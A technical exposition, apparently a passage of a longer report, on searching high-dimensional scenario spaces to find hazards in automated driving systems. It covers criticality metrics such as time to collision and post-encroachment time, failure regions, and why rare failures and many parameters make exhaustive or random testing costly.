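# Searching High-Dimensional Driving Scenario Spaces for Hazards

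## Logical scenarios, hazard scores and the aims of a search

Scenario-based testing checks the safety of automated driving systems, the software and hardware that drive a vehicle without a person at the controls. Engineers describe a type of traffic situation, such as a car braking hard on a motorway, and run the driving system through many versions of it, mostly in a simulator. The older method, driving a very long way and counting what went wrong, was good enough for driver assistance. For higher levels of automation, *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) ruled it out on cost, and *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) called it infeasible because of the distance test cars would have to cover.

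Simulation is now formally part of vehicle approval. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and real-world trials as the ways to show this.

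The system under test is the driving software, or the part of it being tested, and the ego vehicle is the vehicle it controls. The system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and kinds of traffic in which its makers designed it to work. A motorway pilot that works only in dry weather below 130 km/h has a small ODD, and a robotaxi in a city has a large one. In their review of the field, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) observe that testers usually limit what they must examine by narrowing the ODD. They add that this approach has a weakness, because nobody has a method for defining an ODD completely. An automated car should tolerate some bad driving by others, so after a crash it can be unclear whether the system was deficient or the other driver had taken it outside its ODD.

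### One cut-in at three levels

Most of the field defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, where a scene is a snapshot of the road, the things moving on it and the relations between them. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer noticed that engineers need these descriptions in incompatible forms, because experts analysing hazards work with sentences while a test bench requires numbers. They therefore separated three levels of abstraction, which they illustrated with a car following a truck round a motorway bend. A cut-in, where a car moves over from the next lane, works just as well as an example.

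The functional scenario for the cut-in is the sentence "On a straight two-lane motorway, a car in the neighbouring lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane a short way ahead of it." The words come from an agreed vocabulary, so replacing "straight" with "curved" gives another functional scenario.

The logical level replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. The ego vehicle might travel at 20 to 36 m/s and the other car at 15 to 36 m/s. The gap between them when the lane change begins might be 5 to 60 m, and the lane change might take 2 to 6 seconds. Engineers can add a probability distribution for each range if they know how often the values occur in traffic. They can also add conditions that relate parameters to each other, such as requiring the other car to be slower than the ego vehicle.

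Choosing one value from each range produces a concrete scenario, such as one with the ego vehicle at 30 m/s, the other car at 25 m/s, a gap of 15 m and a lane change lasting 3 seconds. Only concrete scenarios can be simulated. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) also describes the reverse process, in which engineers can extract concrete scenarios from a recorded motorway drive and sort them into existing logical scenarios.

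In mathematical terms a logical scenario with $n$ parameters is a product of ranges,

$$X = V_1 \times V_2 \times \dots \times V_n \subset \mathbb{R}^n,$$

and the cut-in above is the four-dimensional box $[20,36]\times[15,36]\times[5,60]\times[2,6]$. This box is the scenario space, and a concrete scenario is one point $x$ in it. Conditions between parameters cut pieces off the box. In practice the pieces often stay on: Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, report that practitioners have not taken up such relations and that OpenSCENARIO, the common file format for driving scenarios, did not standardise them for logical scenarios. A search over the plain box can therefore spend runs on combinations that its author never meant to include.

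The same 2025 paper clears up an ambiguity in the word "concrete". The point $x$ fixes the starting positions and the scripted behaviour of the other cars, but the ego vehicle's behaviour depends on the driving system and emerges during the run. Two driving systems given the same $x$ will produce different sequences of scenes, and one may crash where the other does not. Which parts of the scenario space are dangerous therefore depends on both the logical scenario and the particular driving system, and can change with a new software version.

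### From a point to a score

In each test, a program writes the values in $x$ into a scenario file, and the simulator places the vehicles accordingly. At each small time step, the simulator sends the traffic situation to the driving system, which returns steering and braking commands. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward by one step and repeats the exchange until the scenario is over. The test produces a log of positions and speeds. A criticality metric, a formula for how close the traffic came to harm, turns each moment of the log into a number, and a rule such as taking the worst value reduces those numbers to one. The whole process is a function $f$ that maps a point $x$ to a score $f(x)$.

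This function is a black box to the tester. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses that term for a system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, such as a neural network with millions or billions of parameters, for which existing proof techniques are generally too slow. The tester has no formula for $f$ to differentiate or solve, and can learn $f(x)$ only by running a simulation at $x$. Any error in the simulation carries over to $f(x)$, which may therefore differ from what would happen on a real road.

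The oldest popular metric is time to collision (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972 and which, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), is still the most used. For two cars in the same lane with a gap $d$ between them,

$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{rear}} - v_{\text{front}}} \quad \text{if } v_{\text{rear}} > v_{\text{front}}, \qquad \mathrm{TTC} = \infty \ \text{otherwise.}$$

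A car at 30 m/s that is 60 m behind a car at 20 m/s closes the gap at 10 m/s, so its time to collision (TTC) is 6 seconds. The formula assumes that both cars keep their present speed, so it is inaccurate if either one speeds up or slows down. Two cars at 30 m/s with 5 m between them have an infinite TTC, although light braking by the front car could cause a crash.

Crossing traffic is a worse case. Suppose one car is 20 m from a crossing point at 10 m/s, and another approaches from the side, 45 m away at 15 m/s. Their centres reach the point after 2.0 and 3.0 seconds. They never occupy it together, so the TTC is infinite from beginning to end. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, warn against relying on TTC alone at urban intersections for this reason. Post-encroachment time (PET) does better there. It measures how long the shared patch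 of road, the conflict area, stood empty between the two vehicles:

$$\mathrm{PET} = t_{\text{entry}}(\text{second vehicle}) - t_{\text{exit}}(\text{first vehicle}).$$

If both cars are 4 m long and 2 m wide, the conflict area is a square with 2 m sides. The first car's rear bumper leaves it after 23 m of travel, at 2.3 seconds, and the second car's front bumper enters it after 42 m, at 2.8 seconds. The PET is 0.5 seconds, which most people would call a near miss. PET can only be computed from the log of a finished encounter, and it is undefined if one of the cars stops short of the conflict area, because there is no second entry to time.

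TTC has a value at every instant, while PET has one value for the whole encounter. The usual way to get a single score from TTC is to take its minimum over the run. Another is to add up the time that TTC spent below some limit. The two scores can rank the same runs differently. For example, the minimum can rate a brief near miss as more hazardous than ten seconds of tailgating, while the time below the limit rates the tailgating as more hazardous. Westhofen and colleagues decline to name a best rule and call for comparative experiments.

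The last component is a threshold $\delta$. With minimum TTC as the score, a low $f(x)$ means danger, and the test at $x$ counts as a failure when $f(x) < \delta$. Many authors reverse the scale so that a high score means danger. Thresholds deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. *LAMBDA* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets its threshold at 0.5 seconds on the grounds that a crash is then mostly unavoidable. For a car braking at 8 m/s² behind a car that holds its speed, this is true only when the closing speed exceeds 8 m/s. At a closing speed of $v$ metres per second, the remaining gap is $0.5v$ metres, and the braking car needs $v^2/16$ metres to match the speed of the car in front. Below 8 m/s it can still avoid contact, but the run counts as a failure anyway.

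### A graded score or a verdict

A function $f$ that returned only "crash" or "no crash" would be simpler, but it could not guide a search before the first crash. If failures fill one ten-thousandth of the scenario space, random sampling needs ten thousand runs on average to hit one, and every run before that returns the same result. Identical results don't favour one part of the space over another, so no algorithm can use them to choose the next test better than a method that spreads its tests evenly.

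A graded score ranks the runs that did not crash. Suppose that three cut-ins with gaps of 50, 35 and 20 m give minimum TTCs of 4.0, 2.6 and 1.3 seconds. All three passed, but the falling TTCs show that the next test should use a shorter gap. Corso and colleagues call such a score a cost function and recommend it wherever failures are rare. *scenoRITA* (2021) scores a test higher the closer the ego vehicle comes to an obstacle, on the intuition that closer passes are more likely to become collisions. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) combines all the near misses in a run. It averages the amounts by which the conflict times fall short of a cut-off $t_c$, then adds the largest shortfall. With a cut-off of 3 seconds and two conflicts of 2.0 and 0.5 seconds, the shortfalls are 1.0 and 2.5, and the score is 1.75 + 2.5 = 4.25. Adding the largest shortfall keeps a run with one very close call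 from scoring low because its other conflicts were mild.

Safety rules written in formal logic can also be graded by a score called robustness. For the rule "always stay more than 2 m from other vehicles", the robustness of a run is the car's smallest distance to another vehicle, in metres, minus 2. A value of 0.3 means the car nearly broke the rule, and a negative value shows by how much the car broke it.

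A search guided by a score still needs a pass/fail verdict. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) separates the fitness function, which steers the search, from the oracle, which decides pass or fail. In its lane-keeping example, the fitness is the car's largest distance from the centre line, and the oracle declares a failure when that distance exceeds a set limit. *OpenSBT* (2023), a software framework for such searches, makes the same separation because the best-scoring tests that an algorithm returns may not contain any failures. The driving system may be good enough that the worst case found is mild.

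A graded score helps a search only where it varies. Near an intersection, the minimum TTC can easily be infinite over half the scenario space, and there it gives the search no more guidance than a verdict would. One remedy is to score the smallest distance that two vehicles will reach on their predicted paths, which is finite even when they miss each other. Searches also tend to assume smoothness, meaning that a small change in $x$ produces a small change in $f(x)$. Neurohr and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, doubt that this assumption is safe when the driving system perceives the road through machine learning, because a tiny change in the sensor input can flip a classification. The score can then drop from safe to dangerous between two neighbouring points, with no gradual decline in between.

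### The car-following example

Wu and colleagues tested a logical scenario in which only two quantities vary, so its full range of cases can be drawn on paper. The ego vehicle follows a slower car on a motorway, the slower car brakes to a stop, and a third car approaches from behind in the next lane.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Initial speed of the ego vehicle | 30 m/s |
| Initial speed of the car ahead | 20 m/s |
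| Gap to the car ahead | **10 to 110 m** |
| Speed of the rear car in the next lane | **10 to 30 m/s**, constant |
| Distance of the rear car behind the ego vehicle | 50 m |
| Moment at which the car ahead brakes fully | 4 s |
| Failure | minimum TTC below 0.5 s |

The example uses the driving system built into the simulator, Virtual Test Drive. This system receives perfect information about its surroundings, so the example tests decisions and control but not perception errors.

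The ego vehicle is in some difficulty before either car brakes. It is closing at 10 m/s, so its initial TTC ranges from 1 second at the shortest gap to 11 seconds at the longest. If it did nothing for the 4 seconds before the car ahead brakes, it would close 40 m and hit that car first at any gap under 40 m. To match the other car's speed in time, it must decelerate at 5 m/s² when the gap is 10 m, and at less than 0.5 m/s² when the gap is 110 m. When the car ahead then stops, the ego vehicle has to brake, steer into the next lane, or do both.

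Braking fails when the gap ahead is too short, largely regardless of the rear car's speed. Steering fails when the rear car is too near, which depends heavily on its speed. Suppose the ego vehicle drops to 20 m/s almost at once. After 4 seconds, a rear car at 30 m/s has closed from 50 m to about 10 m behind, and a lane change puts the ego vehicle in front of it with a TTC of 1 second. A rear car at 10 m/s has fallen back to about 90 m, and the same lane change is harmless. Steering crashes therefore occur when the rear car is fast and the gap ahead is one at which the driving system chooses to steer. Between the braking crashes and the steering crashes there can be points where the ego vehicle brakes in time or finds the next lane free. A failure region is a connected part of the space in which $f(x)$ falls below the threshold, and a change of tactics by the driving system is a common reason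 for a space to have more than one.

Wu and colleagues simulated all 10,000 points of a 100 by 100 grid to see the true map, which took about 33 hours at 12 seconds a run. The map shows three main failure regions with irregular outlines. They nearly touch and together fill a large part of the square, so the example is an easy one, as its designers concede. The score has a limitation too, because the TTC formula in *LAMBDA* contains only the gap and speeds of the ego vehicle and the car ahead. The rear car can still affect the score, since a blocked lane removes the option of steering, but a collision with the rear car would not register. A score meant to catch both crashes should compute a TTC for each neighbour and keep the smaller.

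### Three aims

People who search a scenario space may want quite different things from it, and the literature does not always say which.

The most modest aim, called falsification, is to find one failure, meaning any $x$ with $f(x) < \delta$. A single failure shows that the system is unsafe under the chosen criterion. Falsification suits a developer who needs to find a fault quickly.

A more demanding aim is to find the whole set

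$$X_\delta = \{x \in X : f(x) < \delta\},$$

or at least some point in each of its separate regions. Wu and colleagues call this the black-box coverage problem. Neurohr and colleagues, writing in 2020, explain what is at stake for a safety argument: if a search misses an entire region, nobody can claim to have tested every critical version of the scenario.

The third aim is a number, the failure probability

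$$P = \int_X \mathbf{1}[f(x) < \delta]\, p(x)\, dx,$$

where $p(x)$ describes how often each combination of parameters occurs in real traffic and the bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Corso and colleagues consider this the quantity that matters for acceptance and certification. It is easy to confuse with the failure share, the fraction of the box that failures occupy. If the car-following system failed at every gap below 20 m and nowhere else, its failure share would be 10 per cent. If only one such encounter in a thousand starts with a gap that short, the failure probability is 0.1 per cent. (The survey by Corso and colleagues also has a task that lies between falsification and probability, finding the most likely failure, which is the $x$ in $X_\delta$ with the highest $p(x)$.)

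A method can be excellent at falsification and poor at coverage. Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on Holder-Table, a standard mathematical test function of two variables with four equally high peaks, one near each corner of a square. They defined failure as a value close to the peak height and ran several search algorithms. One of them, LaMCTS, divides the space into promising and unpromising parts and samples the promising ones more heavily. It found one peak, which was enough for falsification, but it kept sampling there because each good result made the surrounding area look more promising. Its coverage score levelled off at about 0.25, where 1 means that all four peaks are covered.

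On the motorway, a search with the same habit would find a crash at a gap of 12 m, explore the neighbourhood and return several hundred failures, all braking failures at short gaps. The engineers would make the car keep a longer distance, repeat the search near the old failures, find them gone, and ship a car that still swerves into the path of a fast vehicle behind it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes how falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

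*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) proposes estimating the failure probability directly, since a method that does so will also find failures and can pick out the most likely one. That is right, but a good estimate does not guarantee that the method has found every failure region. Suppose the braking region has a probability of one in a thousand and the steering region one in a hundred thousand. An estimate that misses the steering region is wrong by only about 1 per cent, which is less than the statistical noise in most such estimates, yet it has missed one of the two regions. An estimate that misses the braking region instead will be about a hundredth of the true probability.

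Neurohr and colleagues suggested in 2020 that missed regions could be found by running the optimiser repeatedly from different starting points or with different step lengths. The easier a region is to hit, the more this helps. Every restart may miss a small region far from the others, and since the tester does not know beforehand how many regions there are, finding the same two each time is weak evidence that there is no third.

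## Why the space outgrows exhaustive testing

Only testing the whole scenario space guarantees finding every failure region. Most parameters vary continuously, so in practice this means simulating every point on a grid. Adding parameters multiplies the number of grid points. The smaller the part of the space that failures fill, the more tests it takes to hit one. These two difficulties are separate, though people often treat them as one, since a space with fifty parameters may be full of failures and a space with two may contain a single tiny failure region.

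### Counting the cases

A grid with $n$ values for each of $d$ parameters has $n^d$ points. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) ran every point of such a grid in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*. They tested a motion planner, the component that chooses a car's path and speed, on a straight two-lane highway behind a slower car. They varied the ego vehicle's speed from 5 to 25 m/s and the other car's speed from 0 to 20 m/s, both in steps of 2 m/s, and the starting distance from 50 to 100 m in steps of 5 m. Each parameter took 11 values, giving 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 cases. At 12 seconds a run, the time Wu and colleagues needed in their car-following example, the full grid would take under four and a half hours of computing.

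Then they added three parameters: the car's sideways position in its lane, the speed of a side gust, and the road friction. Testing eleven values of each of the six parameters would have required 1,771,561 runs, or about 246 days at 12 seconds a run. They instead ran 19,800 cases on a grid of 5 × 5 × 11 × 3 × 6 × 4 points. Given the parameter ranges, this means the speeds now moved in steps of 5 m/s instead of 2.

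A coarser grid leaves wider gaps between test points. This one divides the space into 4 × 4 × 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 4,800 cells, and a failure region nearly as large as a cell can fit inside one without touching a grid point. Even if all 19,800 runs had passed, the space could still contain one or more failure regions, each filling almost 1/4,800 of its volume.

The three-parameter grid had 108 failures in 1,331 cases, or 8 per cent, and the six-parameter grid had 6,894 in 19,800, or 35 per cent. In some failures the car left the road, and in others the planner's optimisation program found no valid plan from the starting conditions. The planner does not model wind or friction, so gusts and slippery roads pushed the car off the road far more often, raising the share of such cases from 4 to 31 per cent. The share with no valid plan hardly changed, going from 3.9 to 3.6 per cent. The six-parameter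 grid had 720 cases with no valid plan, which is the number that would result if the same ten combinations of speed and distance failed at all 72 settings of position, wind and friction. For that kind of failure, the extra parameters seem to have multiplied the number of tests by 72 without changing the results.

### Where the parameters come from

The Pegasus project sorted the things that can influence a drive into six layers: the road, traffic infrastructure and rules, temporary changes to these, moving objects, the environment, and communication such as digital maps. Zhang and colleagues use these layers in their review and add a seventh for the ego vehicle's internal state and the behaviour of any driver. The road layer alone includes curvature, slope and surface.

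Other road users add parameters fastest. Suppose a cut-in has four parameters and an engineer adds three more cars, each with a starting distance, a speed, a moment when it starts braking and a braking strength. The scenario now has 16 parameters, and a grid with 11 values for each grows from 14,641 points to about 46 quadrillion.

These cars still follow simple scripts. A more realistic car can change its speed throughout the run, so its motion is a trajectory, a series of values over time. If the engineer chooses a new acceleration every half second for ten seconds, the motion has 20 parameters instead of one. With five possible accelerations at each step, there are about 95 trillion trajectories, and simulating them all at 12 seconds each would take about 36 million years. Many are unrealistic, such as those that alternate between full throttle and full braking, because choosing each value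 from a separate range ignores how the values in a real trajectory depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues report that most studies of this kind search for a trajectory step by step, as a sequence of decisions, instead of treating it as a single point in a high-dimensional space.

Leaving parameters out keeps the grid small enough to run, but it hides some failures. Zhang and colleagues assume that no logical scenario ever fully represents the situation described in words, because nobody can list every relevant parameter. The simulation holds each omitted parameter at one value, so the grid misses every failure that needs a different value. In the three-parameter grid of Awasthi and colleagues, the planner runs off the road in 4 per cent of 1,331 cases, mostly when it approaches a much slower car from a short distance. Those results don't show that wind and ice would make it leave the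 road across most of its speed range.

### What smoothness can save

A tester who knows that the score changes gradually can infer something about points that nobody has simulated, and might hope to get by with a sparse grid. The usual way to make "gradually" precise is the Lipschitz condition. Rescale every parameter so that its range runs from 0 to 1. The score $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for any two points $x$ and $x'$,

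$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \cdot \max_i |x_i - x'_i| .$$

On a grid with spacing $h$, every point lies within $h/2$ of some grid point in each parameter, so its score differs from the score at that grid point by at most $Lh/2$. Keeping this error to at most $\varepsilon$ requires a spacing of $2\varepsilon/L$ or less, which takes roughly $(L/2\varepsilon)^d$ grid points. With $L = 2$ this becomes $(1/\varepsilon)^d$. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives the same order of magnitude for a function known only to be Lipschitz.

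If the score is minimum time to collision in seconds and $L = 2$, it can change by at most 2 seconds between any two points of the space. Determining it everywhere to within 0.1 seconds still takes 100 runs for two parameters, a million for six and ten billion for ten. At 12 seconds a run, that is 20 minutes, 139 days and 3,800 years. Liu and Feng use this example to explain the "curse of dimensionality", a term Richard Bellman coined for problems in dynamic programming. The volume of a space grows so quickly with its dimension that any practical amount of data becomes sparse.

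The bound holds however the tests are chosen. Suppose every run so far has returned the same harmless score. A dip of depth $\varepsilon$ fits inside any untested cube with sides of $2\varepsilon/L$ without changing any earlier result. No algorithm can rule out a dip in such a cube without testing inside it, and there are about $(L/2\varepsilon)^d$ of these cubes.

This bound is a worst case, which assumes that the dip could be anywhere and could depend on every parameter. Driving scores often have a lower effective dimension, meaning that only a few parameters, or combinations of them, noticeably change the outcome. If only two of six parameters matter, a grid over those two is enough, provided the tester knows which two. The bound can also underestimate the difficulty, because a driving score can jump where the system switches from braking to steering. A function with a jump is not Lipschitz,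 so no grid spacing guarantees a limit on the error.

### How many tests it takes to hit a rare failure

Random testing makes the effect of rarity easy to calculate. Suppose each test is an independent, uniform draw from the scenario space and failures fill a share $p$ of it. On average the first failure arrives after $1/p$ runs. The average flatters the method, since the chance of having seen no failure after $1/p$ runs is still about 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure, the number of runs $N$ must satisfy

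$$(1-p)^N \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If failures fill one ten-thousandth of the space, that is 30,000 runs, or 100 hours at 12 seconds each.

This formula does not depend on the dimension. In a scenario with 50 parameters, for example, the system might fail exactly when the gap to the car ahead lies in the shortest tenth of its range, regardless of the other 49 parameters. The failure share is then 0.1, and 29 random runs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. The other parameters do not increase the number of random runs needed, because each run tries a new gap. A grid with 11 values per parameter would have more than $10^{52}$ points but would test only 11 gaps, repeating each one for every combination of the other 49 parameters.

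The number of parameters matters when a failure needs several conditions at once. If each of $d$ parameters must lie in one particular tenth of its range, failures occupy $0.1^d$ of the space.

| Parameters that must each lie in a particular tenth | Failure share | Random runs for a 95% chance of one failure | Time at 12 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 1% | about 300 | 1 hour |
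| 3 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | 10 hours |
| 6 | 0.0001% | about 3 million | 417 days |

Wu and colleagues measured this growth on mathematical test functions. With two parameters, random sampling needed around 50,000 runs to map the failure regions well. They then built a function of five parameters with five separate failure regions, each a small ball that a test hits only if all five values are close to the ball's center. Random sampling found none of these regions in 50,000 runs. They estimated that mapping them would take about 300 million runs, or 114 years on a simulator that takes 12 seconds per run.

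For the planner on the two-lane highway, by contrast, failures were easier to find with more parameters. Random testing would have needed about 12 runs on average to find a failure in the three-parameter space and only 3 in the six-parameter space, although the larger space's grid had fifteen times as many cases. Finding the smaller failure region, where the planner found no valid plan, would have taken about 26 runs on average with three parameters and about 28 with six. Awasthi and colleagues report that Bayesian optimisation needed one to two orders of magnitude fewer runs than the grid, but they do not compare it with random sampling. A high parameter count is therefore weak evidence that hazards will be hard to find. The number of conditions a failure needs at the same time, and how narrow each one is, matter more.

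### Failure share and failure probability

The rules $1/p$ and $3/p$ hold however the tests are drawn, but the value of $p$ depends on the method. If tests are drawn uniformly from the scenario space, $p$ is the failure share, and if they follow real traffic, $p$ is the failure probability. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) aims to estimate the failure probability rather than prove that the car always behaves correctly, because "correct" is hard to define. Its example is a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind. Whether that was correct depends on whom the car endangered and how strictly the specification forbids running a red light.

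Failure share depends on the ranges that the engineers chose. Awasthi and colleagues let the wind reach 25 m/s, a whole gale, and let the road friction fall to 0.2, which represents ice. One case in 24 on their grid combines the strongest wind with the iciest road, far more often than any driver would meet that combination. Their 35 per cent failure share therefore reflects the ranges they searched and is a poor guide to how often the planner would fail in use. The choice of ranges can also lower the share. If they had extended the range of starting distances from 100 m to 150 m and found no failures in the new half, the share would have halved with no change in the planner.

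The probability of failure may also be larger than the failure share. Suppose the speed of the car ahead can range from 0 to 50 m/s, and a system misjudges that car only at speeds between 25 and 27 m/s. The failure share is 4 per cent, but on a motorway where half the traffic drives at 25 to 27 m/s, about half of all encounters would end in a failure.

Estimating the probability requires knowing more about traffic than estimating the share does, including how the parameters vary together. Suppose gales blow during 1 per cent of driving hours and roads are slippery during 5 per cent. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.05 per cent of hours. But storms bring rain and snow, and if roads are slippery during half of all gale hours, the two coincide in 0.5 per cent of hours, ten times as often. Zhang and colleagues found that some studies treat the parameters as independent and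 others model the correlations.

### The mileage argument

Before simulation took over, the natural way to draw tests from real traffic was to drive in it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to go. If $R$ is the chance of getting through a mile without a failure and $C$ is the confidence required, the number of failure-free miles is

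$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R},$$

which is the formula for random testing with a mile in place of a simulation run. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an autonomous fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered roughly 1.3 million miles.

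That calculation assumes a fleet with no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years for the same hundred cars. The same arithmetic applies to simulation. Seeing one failure takes about $3/p$ runs, and measuring the failure rate to within 20 per cent takes about $96/p$, some thirty times as many. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles could show acceptable rates for those.

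The assumption of a 100-car fleet is easy to criticize. A contributor to the System Safety mailing list, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, correctly pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in less than six months. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before release, and a company with 100,000 cars in daily use has normally already released them to the public. Changing the software also raises the question of whether miles driven with the old version still count.

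Phil Koopman, writing on the same list, called the RAND paper dated and said that later work had explored the limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, found nothing dated in the questions or the mathematics, and expected similar results from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts from a prior belief about the failure rate. He did criticize Kalra and Paddock for not mentioning Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini, who had made the same argument in aerospace almost a quarter of a century earlier. Ladkin is right about the arithmetic, since the rule $3/p$ still holds. It applies to anyone whose only evidence is miles driven, which is why developers look for other evidence.

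### The curse of rarity

Rare failures also cause problems for learning-based methods. Liu and Feng called this the "curse of rarity" in a 2022 preprint, and the published version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), includes a theorem that quantifies it.

A neural network learns in small steps. For each sample in a batch of training data, the training program computes a gradient, which describes how to change the network's weights to do better on that sample, and then it averages the gradients. Let $Y$ be the gradient of one weight for one sample, $\mu$ its true average, $B$ the set of safety-critical samples and $A$ the set of all others. The usual method averages $Y$ over the whole batch. An alternative replaces $Y$ with zero for every sample in $A$ and averages what is left. The theorem compares the two under two assumptions:

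- The ordinary samples teach nothing on average, so $\mathbb{E}[Y \cdot \mathbf{1}_A] = 0$.
- The squared size of a gradient is unrelated to whether the sample is critical, so $\mathbb{E}[Y^2 \cdot \mathbf{1}_B] = \mathbb{E}[Y^2]\,P(B)$.

Both methods then give $\mu$ on average, but they differ in variance, which measures how far a single estimate tends to stray from the average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \cdot \mathbf{1}_B) = P(B)\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2 \;\le\; P(B)\left(\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2\right) = P(B)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

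The inequality holds because $P(B)$ is at most 1. Liu and Feng define rarity as $r = -\log_{10} P(B)$, so one critical sample in a million corresponds to a rarity of 6. The usual method's variance is at least $10^r$ times that of the alternative. Ordinary samples produce gradients as large as those from critical samples, and these gradients cancel out only over many samples. Until then, they obscure the useful signal.

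Liu and Feng interpret this to mean that the usual method's variance grows exponentially with rarity. That follows only if the alternative's variance stays about the same as critical samples become rarer, which they take to be roughly true. This assumption is doubtful because $Y \cdot \mathbf{1}_B$ is zero for almost every sample when $B$ is rare, and its variance normally shrinks along with $P(B)$. More plausibly, the usual method's variance stays constant while $\mu$ falls in proportion to $P(B)$, since only critical samples contribute to $\mu$. The number of samples needed for a given relative precision is proportional to the variance divided by $\mu^2$, so it grows as $1/P(B)^2$ for the usual method and as $1/P(B)$ for the alternative, counting the samples the alternative discards. When one sample in a thousand is critical, the usual method needs a million samples and the alternative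 needs a thousand, up to a constant. Their practical advice to learn only from the critical samples still holds.

They defend the assumptions as approximations. When a network learns to steer other cars into dangerous manoeuvres, uneventful driving provides little to learn from, which supports the claim that ordinary samples contribute nothing to learning. Early in training the weights are random, so gradient size may well be unrelated to danger. The assumption about gradient size fails when counting crashes, where $Y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Ordinary samples then add no noise, and the two methods give identical results. The theorem applies to training a driving system or an adversary to test it, while the rules $3/p$ and $96/p$ apply to counting.

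Learning from critical samples alone also requires deciding which samples are critical. Liu and Feng warn in the preprint that crashes are not enough. A network that trains to avoid crashes also needs near misses in which the car avoided a collision, or its training data contain only penalties and no successes. The minutes of a recorded crash before anything went wrong do not belong in the set.

### Many parameters and rare failures together

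Driving scenarios have many variables, and dangerous events are rare. Each difficulty rules out some remedies for the other. Statisticians have long studied rare events by deliberately sampling dangerous cases more often and correcting for it afterwards, but the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Liu and Feng say this is why most such tests cover only short stretches of driving with few other road users. Deep learning works well with many variables, such as the roughly 50,000 pixels in a modest image, but it needs examples of the rare events. Methods for correcting an imbalance between common and rare classes usually handle ratios below a thousand to one, while in safety-critical driving tasks the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

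Time makes both worse, because a danger can build up from a series of small errors. A camera system that misclassifies a pedestrian in one frame usually recovers in the next, and the danger comes from several misclassifications in a row. Each added frame is one more condition that must hold, like one more row in the table above. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, five in a row would happen once in ten billion sequences. Real errors are not independent, since glare that causes an error in one frame is still there in the next, so long runs of errors are more common than this. Nobody can calculate how much more common from the single-frame error rate.

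Safety improvements also make testing harder. Liu and Feng observe that critical events become rarer as safety improves, which leaves a deep-learning model less to learn from. Kalra and Paddock note that a safer vehicle is harder to assess because it fails less often. If a developer cuts the share of scenarios that cause failures by nine tenths, finding a remaining failure takes ten times as many random runs.

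## Reducing the space before the search

Before seeing any test results, testers can drop parameters, rule out impossible combinations, and spread their runs over what remains. Each step reduces the number of runs needed by assuming something about how the system fails. If the assumption is wrong, the skipped runs may include the ones that would have failed.

### Effective dimension

The effective dimension of a scenario space is the number of parameters, or combinations of parameters, that noticeably change the outcome. It can be lower than the total number of parameters. For example, if a score depends only on the gap between two cars and the difference in their speeds, the space has three parameters (the gap and the two speeds) but an effective dimension of two.

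"Noticeably" needs a tolerance. A score $f$ with $d$ parameters has effective dimension $k$ at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if $k$ is the smallest number of combinations $z_1, \dots, z_k$ of the parameters for which some function $g$ satisfies

$$|f(x) - g(z_1, \dots, z_k)| \le \varepsilon .$$

Checking that this holds at every point would require the exhaustive testing that the tester is trying to avoid, so practical methods measure the average error. The average can be small even when the error is large in one small part of the space, and that part may be a failure region.

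### Sensitivity analysis

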